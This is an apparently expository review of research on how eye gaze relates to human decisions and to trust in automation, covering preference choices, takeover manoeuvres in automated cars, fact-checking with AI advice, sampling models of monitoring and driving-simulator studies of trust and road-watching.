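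Other researchers think gaze merely follows the decision. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* lists studies that found the drift in gaze during perceptual judgements as well as preference judgements, and even when people picked the item they did not want. On this view, people look at whichever item best fits the question they have been asked. *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* describes a similar explanation from Glaholt and Reingold, who argue that people spend longer processing the features that matter to their decision.

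The findings are easier to reconcile than the theories. Studies that found the drift in other judgements too undermine the claim that it is special to liking, but they don't show that looking has no effect on choice. *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* repeated the controlled-looking experiment and found that people preferred the face shown for longer 57 per cent of the time, while exposure time had no effect on which face they judged rounder. But showing one face three times as long changed only seven to nine choices in a hundred, a small effect compared with a drift from 50 to 83 per cent. Probably the decision causes most of the drift, and looking has a slight effect on the decision.

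Gaze predicts a choice only shortly before it is made. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that gaze began to drift toward the chosen option about a second before the key press. The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76 per cent accuracy. The other gaze measures predicted it with 68 per cent accuracy without the last fixation, and the location of the first fixation did not help. The drift also doesn't show why someone is choosing an option. A viewer may take a long last look at a face because they like it, or because the experimenter asked them to pick the less attractive one.

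### Before a takeover manoeuvre

Gaze can predict a lane change further in advance than it can predict which face someone will pick, because drivers take longer to prepare. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) describes a simulator study in which Salvucci and Liu found that drivers began to look more at the rear-view mirror, and less at their own lane, about three seconds before changing lane. Once they had decided to change, they shifted their gaze to the lane they were moving into.

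A driver who receives a takeover request has to gather information and decide within the same few seconds, and her earlier glance habits affect how well she does. According to *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018), Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers who had looked at a non-driving task in a few long glances took over more slowly and were more prone to collisions than drivers who had used many short ones. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted faster than those given seven but took over less well, so a quick reaction is weak evidence of a good decision.

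Where a driver needs to look depends on the manoeuvre. For *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) made the clips that Zhou and colleagues later used, in which viewers chose whether to evade left, evade right, brake or leave the car in control. Evading left is safe only if the left lane is clear, so a driver who chooses it without checking that lane can be right only by luck. Whether a driver is looking at the road is a weak guide to readiness to take over. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Braunagel and colleagues in which it predicted readiness with about 60 per cent accuracy.

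Wu, Louw and colleagues, in *Gaze-based Intention Anticipation over Driving Manoeuvres in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to predict which manoeuvre a driver would choose. They used recordings from the Leeds experiment in which the car ahead braked hard. Their software keeps a running probability for braking, steering left and steering right. At each new fixation, it compares the driver's path of fixations so far with the paths of earlier drivers. It stretches or compresses the records in time, so that two drivers who made the same looks at different speeds still count as similar. For each manoeuvre m, it finds the smallest distance dₘ to an earlier driver who made that manoeuvre, and computes

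cₘ = dₘ / (d_brake + d_left + d_right)

support for m = exp[(1 − cₘ) / 0.1] / Σₖ exp[(1 − cₖ) / 0.1]

With invented distances of 200 for braking, 300 for steering right and 500 for steering left, the support is about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The software multiplies the running probabilities by these values and rescales them to add up to 1. If the next fixation gives the same support, the probability of braking rises from 70 to 88 per cent. Because each comparison covers the whole path, the software counts the early fixations again at every step and gives the leading option too high a probability.

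The software predicted the manoeuvre correctly in 91 per cent of first encounters with the braking car and 94 per cent of second ones. On average, its prediction settled on the correct manoeuvre more than 3.5 seconds before the driver acted. When it used raw gaze samples instead of fixations, its accuracy fell to 77 and 86 per cent.

Those figures rest on little data. The researchers trained on 95 per cent of the cases, which left at most three for testing, and repeated the random split 500 times with the same drivers. A fair comparison would also include a program that always answers "brake". Wu and colleagues could use 124 of a possible 150 encounters. They had 15 crashes in the first encounter and none in the second, whereas Louw and colleagues had counted 19 and four. The unusable cases therefore seem to include about eight crashes, so the sample may be missing some of the worst decisions.

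The software also predicts what a driver will do, even when that action would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that the car could compare the predicted action with the correct one. If the software predicts that the driver will brake and calculates that braking will not prevent a collision, the car could advise her to change lane. But advice gives the driver something else to look at, and it may change how she looks at everything else.

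### Checking facts with AI advice

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, measured such changes in a laboratory. They had 54 people, mostly women under 25, judge whether 12 factual claims were true or false, using a passage of evidence supplied with each claim. Four claims came with no AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice, which the researchers made by reversing the recommendation while keeping its length and format similar. After each claim, participants rated their workload and their confidence from 1 to 7.

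| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Advice of either kind made people more confident, but the differences in correct decisions were not significant. Because every answer was true or false, the last row also shows how often people followed the AI. They did so 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 18 per cent when it was wrong, so they were evidently checking its advice.

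Eye tracking picked up some of this checking. Without advice, people made more and longer fixations on the evidence, and their pupils were larger. That comparison is a little unfair, because the screens with advice had an extra panel competing for attention, and a different layout can also affect pupil size by changing the light reaching the eye. Comparing correct with incorrect advice is cleaner. When the advice was wrong, people made more fixations and saccades on the evidence, moved their eyes more within the advice, and took longer to reach the rating questions.

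Sun and colleagues then trained seven kinds of model to classify each decision from the eye data, testing each model on a person whose data it had not seen. They report that eye data best predicted whether a decision was correct, with about 79 per cent accuracy, but a program that always answered "correct" would have done as well, because people were right 79 per cent of the time. The area under the curve (AUC), which allows for this, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.62.

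The models did somewhat better on workload and confidence, though their performance depended on the condition. One model, XGBoost, classified confidence with 61 per cent accuracy when there was no advice, 71 per cent when the advice was correct and 67 per cent when it was incorrect. A model of workload relied mainly on eye movements and pupil size when the advice was correct, but when it was incorrect, the person's previous experience with AI became one of the most important inputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the link between eye signals and mental state changes with the kind of advice.

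If advice changes how often people look at the evidence, a model trained in one condition may misclassify people in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without advice make 60 fixations on the evidence when their workload is high and 50 when it is low, while people with advice make 45 and 35. A model trained on the first group with a threshold of 55 would classify everyone who received advice as having low workload, including those whose workload was high.

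The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because Sun and colleagues did not train a model in one condition and test it in another. Their separate models for each condition also learned from at most 216 decisions, compared with 648 for a model trained on all three, and results vary more with small samples. For workload, the model trained on all three usually did best.

Software could correct for the presence of advice, since it can record whether it gave any. Correcting for wrong advice is harder, because a system that could detect that its advice was wrong would not give it. Sun and colleagues tested a version that analyzed each decision with the model trained for its condition. This required knowing whether the advice was correct, and it still did no better overall than a model trained on all conditions.

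Adding information about the person was more useful. A short questionnaire on demographics, experience with AI and general readiness to trust technology predicted workload about as well as the eye data did, and combining the two raised one model's accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent.

### Looking at the advice and looking at the evidence

Some researchers use gaze to measure reliance on AI advice directly. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people a spatial puzzle and found that those who spent a larger share of their time looking at the AI's suggestion agreed with it more and reported relying on it more. By contrast, driving researchers usually assume that drivers who look at the road less trust the automation more.

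The two are compatible because they involve looking at different things. In the puzzle, people looked at the advice itself, which they had to read in order to use. A driver who looks at the road is looking at what she would use to check the automation. The evidence passage in Sun and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose as the road, and people looked at it less when the advice was correct, as the driving assumption would predict.

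Even in the puzzle, gaze on the advice is an uncertain sign of reliance. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, reanalysed the recordings of 35 people over 347 puzzles. Participants saw a block structure from the side and filled in a grid to show how it looked from above or below. After they had filled four squares, a suggestion appeared. The researchers computed

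gaze reliance = time on the suggestion / time on the suggestion, picture and grid

agreement = squares that match the suggestion / 16

Halfway through a puzzle, their model predicted the final agreement with the AI's suggestion for people outside its training data, with a typical error of about 0.18, or nearly three squares. But it was already fairly accurate before the puzzle began, using only the puzzle's difficulty and the person's familiarity with AI. At the halfway point, the strongest predictor was how far the person's own answers already matched the suggestion, with a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the number of times their gaze moved to the suggestion.

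This exposes a weakness in using agreement as the reference measure, since people who solve the puzzle themselves will agree with a good AI without relying on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which is how often people accepted the AI's advice when their own first answer differed from it.

Cao and colleagues also point out that someone may study a suggestion because they distrust it, and then act against it. Some participants with a poor AI used its suggestions only to work out how the structure was oriented. AI quality affected how much people's agreement with the suggestions varied from puzzle to puzzle, but had no detectable effect on how much their gaze time varied. Cao and colleagues suspect that people looked at the suggestion whether or not they meant to use it.

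Attention to an AI's explanation is also hard to interpret, because the explanation comes from the AI but people can use it to check the AI's advice. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people separated food facts from myths. Those who tended to leave decisions to others reported relying more on the AI and spent less time reading its explanations, while more vigilant people spent longer. The study measured reading time without an eye tracker, but it shows that spending more time on the AI's text can go with relying on the AI less.

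In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a gaze model of reliance for people who monitor drones with AI-suggested alarms. They reasoned that a correct final answer does not show whether the person verified the alarm.

The same distinction applies to a driver's glances at the dashboard and the road. Suppose the display advises moving left. One driver reads the advice and steers, relying on it. Another reads it but verifies it in the left mirror before steering. Both may look at the display for a second, so measuring only the time spent on the advice would not distinguish them.

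## Why trust should change how often a driver looks at the road

People seem to check less on what they trust, and researchers have tried to make this intuition more rigorous by asking how often a person needs to look at anything. John Senders, who devised the six-dial experiment, began with a result from communications engineering. If a signal contains no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second, which is its bandwidth, then 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct it. A pointer that swings back and forth at most once every four seconds has a bandwidth of 0.25 cycles per second, so an observer needs to look at it every two seconds. A pointer twice as fast needs a look every second.

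When Eisma and colleagues repeated Senders's experiment, they got very similar results, but their participants did not look at regular intervals. Their chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed. Participants also came closer to the 2W rule when the fastest dials were in the middle of the row than when they were at the ends.

The 2W rule does not include trust. It suits someone who must follow every movement of a signal, as a driver does when steering by hand. A driver whose car steers itself only has to catch the car's mistakes, and how often she expects them depends on how much she trusts the car.

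The classic evidence that trust changes monitoring comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to the component's other functions but not to the rest of the plant.

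Later researchers have repeated the experiment without settling this point. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant in software and ran it with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Muir and Moray had found that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. In Lee's experiments, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee measured trust ratings, performance and time spent in automatic mode, so these experiments did not test the link between trust and monitoring.

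### What a look costs

Thomas Sheridan asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should sample a system when each look has a cost. A much simpler model, invented here as an illustration, shows how trust could enter the answer. It has three quantities:

- c is the cost of one look at the road, such as losing one's place in a novel.
- r is the rate at which the driver believes the car fails.
- K is the cost of each second that a failure goes unseen.

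If the driver looks every T seconds, her looks cost c/T per second. A failure that begins at a random moment between two looks goes unseen for T/2 seconds on average and so costs KT/2. Failures come at rate r, so the total cost per second is

cost = c/T + rKT/2

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, −c/T² + rK/2 = 0, which gives

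looks per second = 1/T = √(rK / 2c)

If the driver expects a failure every ten minutes (r = 1/600 per second), K is 12 and c is 1, she should look at the road 0.1 times a second, or 6 times a minute. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Driver | r | K | c | Looks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1/600 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Believes the car fails a quarter as often | 1/2,400 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
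| Has a novel four times as costly to interrupt | 1/600 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Thinks a failure would do a quarter of the harm | 1/600 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last three drivers all look at the road three times a minute, so a camera that counts looks can't distinguish them, even though only one thinks the car is more reliable. Squaring the formula shows that the frequency of looks gives the ratio rK/c, but not r, K or c separately. If a researcher can hold K and c fixed by keeping the same driver on the same road with the same book, a fall from 6 looks a minute to 3 means that r has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. Those conditions are hard to meet on a real journey.

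Even with K and c fixed, how often a driver looks is an insensitive measure of belief, because the frequency halves only when belief changes fourfold. Counts over a single minute are also noisy, so separating 6 looks a minute from 3 takes several minutes of recording. Two drivers with identical beliefs could also settle on quite different habits, because looking at the wrong rate makes little difference. In the starting case, looking at half the rate given by the formula raises the total cost by only 25 per cent.

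In a Level 3 car, r should count only failures the car does not warn about. If a driver believes the car will issue a takeover request for three out of four failures, her r falls to a quarter of its value and her looks at the road fall from 6 to 3. She may rarely look up even if she thinks the car drives badly, because she trusts it to warn her.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Christopher Wickens's SEEV model covers more of what draws the eye. It predicts how much attention an area attracts:

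attention = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

S is salience, how strongly the area stands out, and EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is expectancy, how often the person expects to find something new there, and V is the value of what they might find. The lowercase letters are weights. Expectancy corresponds roughly to r in the look-interval model and value to K, while effort is one component of c. Salience has no counterpart in that model, because a flashing blue light draws a driver's eyes without any calculation. Eisma and colleagues thought their results fitted SEEV, since looking depended on a pointer's angle and speed and the position of its dial, as well as on the pointer's bandwidth.

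Trust should lower the expectancy of the road, but SEEV does not make trust any easier to isolate. One version leaves out salience and effort and divides attention in proportion to expectancy times value. For example, if the road has an expectancy of 2 and a value of 3, and the novel has an expectancy of 3 and a value of 2, both products are 6 and the driver splits her time equally. If trust halves the expectancy of the road, its share falls to 3/(3 + 6), or a third. If the value of the novel doubles instead, the road's share falls to 6/(6 + 12), also a third. A lower monitoring ratio, like a lower monitoring frequency, could therefore reflect either more trust or a more interesting novel.

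### Experiments with several tasks at once

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) tested these influences with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, NASA software that imitates the work of a flight deck. Undergraduates steered a drifting target with a joystick while monitoring a set of gauges with the help of an alarm that was right 70 per cent of the time. When steering was harder, participants looked less at the gauges and alarm and trusted the alarm less. In the pasteurisation plant, by contrast, less looking went with more trust. Lower trust appeared to account for the change in gaze in the first of the study's two experiments but not in the second.

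In 2020, Tetsuya Sato and colleagues added perceived risk to a similar design. They later wrote that harder steering lowered trust in the alarm's performance only when people perceived high risk. According to the 2020 paper's title, however, trust increased under high workload with risk, so the direction of the effect needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, then varied how well people had to steer. They analysed data from 34 students, who steered, monitored the gauges with the 70 per cent alarm and kept two fuel tanks topped up. Each student did a 20-minute block of easy steering and another of hard steering. In each block the alarm gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false ones. One group had to steer better than in practice, by one standard deviation of their own practice error.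 The other group could steer worse by the same amount, which freed attention for the other tasks.

| | Easy steering | Hard steering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on steering | 32% | 46% |
| Share of gaze on gauges and alarm | 13% | 11% |
| Share of gaze on fuel | 45% | 36% |
| Trust in the alarm's performance, steering-first group | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Trust in the alarm's performance, other group | 45.5 | 40.4 |

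The gaze figures are averages across the two groups, and the trust scale runs from 5 to 60. The steering result shows that a competing task draws gaze. The target drifted at 0.06 cycles per second in the easy block and 0.12 in the hard one, so by the 2W rule people should have looked at it twice as often in the hard block. The share of gaze on the target rose by a factor of about 1.4, though share of time need not change in proportion to the number of looks.

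Instructions about which task to put first mattered more than difficulty. The steering-first group spent 10 per cent of the time looking at the gauges and alarm, compared with 14 per cent in the other group. The steering-first group also responded more slowly to real warnings and handled 11 per cent of them wrongly, against 3 per cent. Yet averaged over both blocks, trust in the alarm's performance was 42.8 in one group and 43.0 in the other. A trust measure based on gaze would have shown a difference between the groups that the questionnaire did not show.

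Sato and colleagues explain the drop in trust under hard steering by arguing that people who look less at the alarm see less of how it behaves, misjudge it and trust it less. On this account gaze affects trust, whereas Muir and Moray's finding suggests that trust affects gaze. Both could happen in the same person, and the first effect would tend to make the correlation between gaze and trust positive while the second would tend to make it negative.

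I'd be wary of the information account, though,

 because the results ran against the prediction. Sato and colleagues had expected hard steering to lower trust in the steering-first group, who looked at the alarm least, and it lowered trust only in the other group. They suggest that the instruction fixed people's attention on steering, so that difficulty could no longer shift it, but they arrived at that explanation after seeing the data. Nor is it obvious why ignorance should breed distrust. The alarm erred only by sounding when nothing was wrong, and a person has to look at the gauge to discover that, so people who looked less might have noticed fewer errors and trusted the alarm more.

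The area of interest also included both the alarm light and the gauges, so a look there could mean that someone was reading the alarm or checking it against the gauges. Harder steering lowered trust on a scale based on Lee and See's theory, but not reliably on Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale, even though the same people filled in both after the same blocks.

Yamani and colleagues reanalysed gaze data from Sato and colleagues using transition entropy, a measure of how unpredictably gaze moves between areas. Higher entropy was associated with higher trust in the alarm's performance, but not with trust in how it worked or in its designers' intentions. Perhaps people who trusted the alarm felt free to let their eyes wander.

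Task load could also produce that correlation. Someone with time to spare may look from any of the three displays to either of the others at random, which gives a transition entropy of 1 bit. Someone struggling to steer may return to the target after every look elsewhere. Half of those moves are then certain and the other half are a random choice between two displays, so the entropy is 0.5 bits. If hard steering also lowers trust, entropy and trust will fall together even if neither affects the other. The result may not carry over to cars either, because a trusting driver could spend an hour looking back and forth between the novel and the road, which is perfectly predictable and so has zero entropy.

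### Practice, tiredness and mental effort

Trust tends to change over a journey, and so do several other things that affect looking. One is practice. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, in *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, had 52 BMW employees switch between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in a simulator, in five rounds. They counted how often each driver's gaze moved between the road, the instruments, the controls and another task while making the switch. For the change from manual driving to Level 2, the counts fitted the curve

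gaze switches = 10.41 + 33.71 × N^(−4.805)

where N is the number of the attempt. That gives about 44 on the first attempt and 12 on the second. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for time, and drivers who complete a switch faster have less time to look around. The experiment also covers only the moments of switching, not the long stretches between them. Still, a driver whose gaze settles down in her first hour with a new car may simply have learned where things are.

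Tiredness can also make a driver look at the road less often. In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. Monitoring should therefore decline on a long drive even if trust stays the same, so a researcher who sees fewer looks at the road in the second hour must rule out boredom before attributing the change to growing trust.

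Mental effort can raise a driver's monitoring ratio even when her trust in the car has not fallen. A difficult phone call, for example, tends to hold her gaze on the road centre.

### Correct sampling and complacency

When an operator misses a failure, investigators often blame complacency, meaning that the operator trusted the automation too much and stopped checking it. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that this means blaming the operator for what may be a fault in the system's design. They also argued that nobody can call monitoring inadequate without first working out how much would have been adequate. Moray later called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic", monitoring below that rate complacent, and monitoring above it sceptical.

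A missed automation failure is poor evidence of complacency because even a driver who monitors optimally misses some. For example, if a driver correctly looks up every ten seconds, but an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the driver notices it within five, the driver will miss half of the failures.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) applies this argument. The study assigned penalties to the ways people divided their attention in a multi-task flight simulation, calculated the strategy with the lowest penalty and compared it with earlier data. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than this strategy would have allowed. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

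In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That contradicts the look-interval model, in which drivers who expect fewer failures look less often. The difference probably depends on how failures cause harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure is harmless if the driver notices it within 10 seconds and loses her 600 units if she doesn't. With c still at 1, looking every 10 seconds catches every failure at a loss of 0.1 units a second. Never looking loses 1 unit a second if the car fails every 10 minutes and 0.25 if it fails every 40, so looking every 10 seconds is the best policy in both cases. Not looking at all becomes better only when she expects less than one failure every 100 minutes. With a deadline like this, growing trust doesn't change how often she should look until she expects failures to be rare enough that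 she should stop looking altogether, so a smooth correlation between trust and looking would be the wrong thing to search for.

Whether looking rarely is a mistake also depends on whether it is judged against the failure rate the driver believes or the true one. A driver who believes that the car fails every 40 minutes, and looks up three times a minute, is looking as often as she should for that rate. If the car really fails every ten minutes, her error lies in her trust, and telling her to pay more attention would not address it. Another driver knows the true rate and looks just as rarely because he would rather read. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, wanted investigators to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. Gaze data can't answer that, since both drivers look up three times a minute.

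When failures are rare, a driver's experience is a poor guide to how often they happen. After 100 hours without seeing a failure, she can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one every 33 hours. Even this assumes she would have noticed every failure. If she spent those hours reading, she would have noticed only those still going on when she looked up.

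## What studies of automated driving found about trust and road monitoring

Muir and Moray found that people monitor automation less when they trust it, but their study used a simulated plant. In 2016 Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated car. Their 35 drivers did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. The researchers counted how often the drivers looked at the automation and what it was doing, and compared this monitoring frequency with the drivers' own ratings of trust.

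Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who reported more trust in the automation monitored less often. They examined dispositional, situational and learned trust separately and found a consistent relationship with gaze. Trust also rose during the session, and drivers monitored less often as it rose. The researchers argued that gaze measures trust more directly than other kinds of behaviour, and that with refinement a car might infer its driver's trust from gaze.

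Giving everyone the same demanding task was sensible, because it makes what drivers give up by looking at the road more similar from one driver to the next. The weak point is the small sample. With 35 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.33 in size to pass the usual 5 per cent test. If a sample that size gives a correlation of −0.4, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.65. The change over the session is more interesting because it compares the same drivers at different times, so their lasting habits matter less, although practice and boredom also build up over a session.

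Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, measured skin conductance as well as gaze. Skin conductance, or electrodermal activity, rises when people sweat slightly, as they do when alarmed or excited. Participants who trusted the car more monitored the road less, paid more attention to another task and had lower skin conductance. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted trust better than either did alone. This is encouraging, but adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit to the same data, so the combination needs to be tested on new drivers.

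### Choosing drivers by their trust

Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, compared drivers who initially trusted automated driving with drivers who distrusted it. They emailed a nine-question trust scale to 90 people and invited 20 of the most trustful and 20 of the most distrustful to a simulator, where a Level 4 automated car drove along a motorway at 130 km/h for about half an hour. Drivers did not have to watch the road and could not take over. They could do what they liked, and spent most of the time on their phones, on a tablet or reading. The researchers coded each driver's gaze by hand from video, at ten samples per second.

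Distrustful drivers spent 43.4 per cent of the time looking at the driving environment, compared with 28.3 per cent for trustful drivers. The driving environment included the mirrors, the dashboard and a strip showing the state of the automation. Trust group accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation between drivers (partial η² = 0.114). The number of glances did not differ reliably between the groups. If the groups glanced equally often, the distrustful drivers' glances were on average about 50 per cent longer (43.4/28.3 = 1.53).

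In this study, the monitoring ratio tracked trust but the monitoring frequency didn't, whereas Hergeth and colleagues found that frequency did. The difference probably comes from the tasks the drivers were given. A driver who stares at the road for five minutes because she doesn't trust the car makes one glance, the same number as a driver who looks up once from a novel. With a demanding task, drivers have to keep looking back at it, so those who distrust the car check the road in many short glances, and the frequency rises with distrust.

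Drivers in Manchon and colleagues' study could not have prevented a crash by watching the road, so their glances at it probably reflected unease or curiosity more than supervision. The study may therefore be a fairly pure test of trust but a poor guide to how drivers behave when their attention matters.

The gap between 43 and 28 per cent also overstates how well trust predicts monitoring among ordinary drivers, because Manchon and colleagues left out the people with middling trust scores. If trust among the 90 followed a bell curve and its link with monitoring was linear, a gap of this size corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.25 across all of them, and trust would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in monitoring. Part of that link may come from the questionnaire, since one of its nine questions asked whether the person could confidently do something else instead of monitoring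 the driving environment. Drivers who said they could, and then watched the road less, would strengthen the correlation without necessarily showing that trust affects behaviour.

Gender also complicates the comparison, because 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, compared with six of the trustful drivers. In a regression on the coded video, distrustful drivers were more likely than trustful ones to be looking at the driving environment, and women were less likely than men by about the same amount. If the gender effect is real, the difference between distrustful and trustful drivers would have been larger in groups balanced by gender. But all 564,787 data points in the regression came from 38 people, and Manchon and colleagues found no effect of gender in their other analyses.

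### Trust and habit over half an hour

Trust rose during the drive among both distrustful and trustful drivers, and the number of looks at the driving environment fell by 28 per cent, mostly after the first ten minutes. The rise in trust does not seem to explain the fall in looking. Trust rose by 0.77 points on the nine-question scale among the distrustful drivers and by only 0.08 among the trustful ones, but looking fell similarly in both groups.

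The difference between the groups' changes in trust may have arisen because the researchers selected people with extreme scores. People who score unusually low or high on one occasion tend to score nearer the average on the next, even if nothing has changed. If everyone's trust rose by about 0.43 points, and this effect added 0.35 to the low scores and took 0.35 off the high ones, the result would be almost exactly the changes that Manchon and colleagues recorded. Trust and looking would then have changed by similar amounts in both groups. The data fit both this explanation and a real difference between the groups. Manchon and colleagues also acknowledge that drivers may have got used to the simulator.

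Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, also compared people by their ratings but got a different result. They split 48 drivers in Dalian, China, into two groups at the average score on a 21-question trust scale. The drivers watched videos on a tablet mounted at the centre of the steering wheel while the car drove itself along a monotonous motorway, and they had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared.

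The high-trust half of the drivers looked at the videos for significantly longer than the low-trust half (partial η² = 0.116, p = 0.022), but did not look at the road ahead for significantly less time (partial η² = 0.056, p = 0.117). The gap in road-watching was larger in the first ten minutes, when the high-trust half watched the road for about 253 seconds and the low-trust half for 348, if the published figures are in seconds, but it was still just short of significance (p = 0.060). Half the drivers watched variety shows, which a separate panel had rated more interesting, and half watched news. The type of video accounted for more of the variation in road-watching than trust did (partial η² = 0.151).

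The effects of trust on looking at the tablet and at the road are in the same direction and fall on either side of an arbitrary significance threshold, so they don't show that trust affects one kind of looking and not the other. A reviewer sorting articles by whether they found a link could put this one in either group, depending on which result they used.

The low-trust drivers also rated the drive as more mentally demanding and effortful. Perhaps distrust made the drive more demanding, or drivers who found it demanding became distrustful. Either way, a camera that detected more road-watching in this group would have measured workload as well as trust.

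### Changing trust on purpose

Comparing drivers by their self-rated trust cannot show that trust affects how much they watch the road. In interviews after the drive, Manchon and colleagues' trustful drivers were enthusiastic about being free to do other things, while most of the distrustful drivers felt uncomfortable about using automated driving on the road. A strong wish to read on the way to work, for example, could lead someone both to rate the car generously and to look up less.

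Moritz Körber and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2018, which Manchon and colleagues describe. They gave drivers written or video information that either promoted or lowered trust in the system. Drivers given the trust-promoting information looked at their other task for longer at a time. This is the strongest kind of evidence that trust affects gaze, because the researchers changed what drivers believed about the car instead of sorting them by their existing beliefs. However, a favourable introduction may also suggest that looking away is acceptable, which could lead drivers to look away more without trusting the car any more than before.

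Researchers can also change trust by varying how well the car drives. *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, a thesis by Wang, compared a group whose car performed perfectly with one whose car performed poorly. Trust was higher with the perfect car, and higher trust was associated with less looking at the road. Wang probably also co-authored Walker and colleagues' article, and the two texts probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Bad driving also gives drivers more to look at, since a sudden swerve draws their eyes to the windscreen whatever they think of the system.

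Petersen and colleagues raised drivers' trust by having the car tell them about the road. They reasoned that a driver who doesn't trust the car monitors it constantly and so does worse on other tasks. Better performance on those tasks would then be a sign of trust. But a driver who has just heard that the road ahead is clear has less need to check it, so the information can reduce looking even if trust doesn't change.

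Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found the largest change in trust, in *How Can I Trust You?* They had 40 people drive the same stretch of simulated motorway twice in a Level 3 car, first in sunshine and then in conditions meant to feel risky. The second drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted toward the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how that drive went, though everyone received the full amount. They asked drivers eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

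| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Share of gaze on the video tablet | 42% | 27% |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Trust was lower in the risky drive, and gaze changed with it, as the theory predicts. Trust changed by about 1.8 standard deviations and gaze by 0.7. All participants did the risky drive second, but this probably doesn't matter much, since trust usually grows with use and the order should have made the drop in trust smaller.

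It is unclear what changed the drivers' gaze. Rain and money that depends on the drive are both reasons to watch the road, even in a car the driver trusts completely. The swerves were the only part of the treatment that gave drivers information about the automation's competence. Ebinger and colleagues also compared group averages, and they don't report whether the drivers whose trust fell furthest looked at the road most. A car would depend on that relationship to estimate one driver's trust from gaze.

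In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust ratings fell by about a third after the first swerve. Among drivers who had the early failures, trust was still recovering more than a minute and a half after the second swerve. Monitoring, which Ebinger and colleagues averaged over one-minute periods, rose and fell back without any such delay. If that difference is real, estimating trust from gaze would show it recovering too soon. But the data came from only about 20 people, and one-minute averages may hide a slow change that eight separate trust ratings can show.

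### When trust and gaze come apart

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, found a difference in trust with no matching difference in time spent looking at the road. In their study, 45 people drove a simulated city commute five times over about two weeks in a Level 2 car, which they had to supervise. The car handled everything for 22 of them, but for the other 23 it announced five times per drive that it could not continue and handed over control four seconds later.

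Trust was lower in the group with handovers than in the other group (3.21 against 3.54, partial η² = 0.178), but both groups looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time. Over the five drives, the trust people reported before setting off rose by 0.72 standard deviations, but the share of time they spent looking away did not reliably change.

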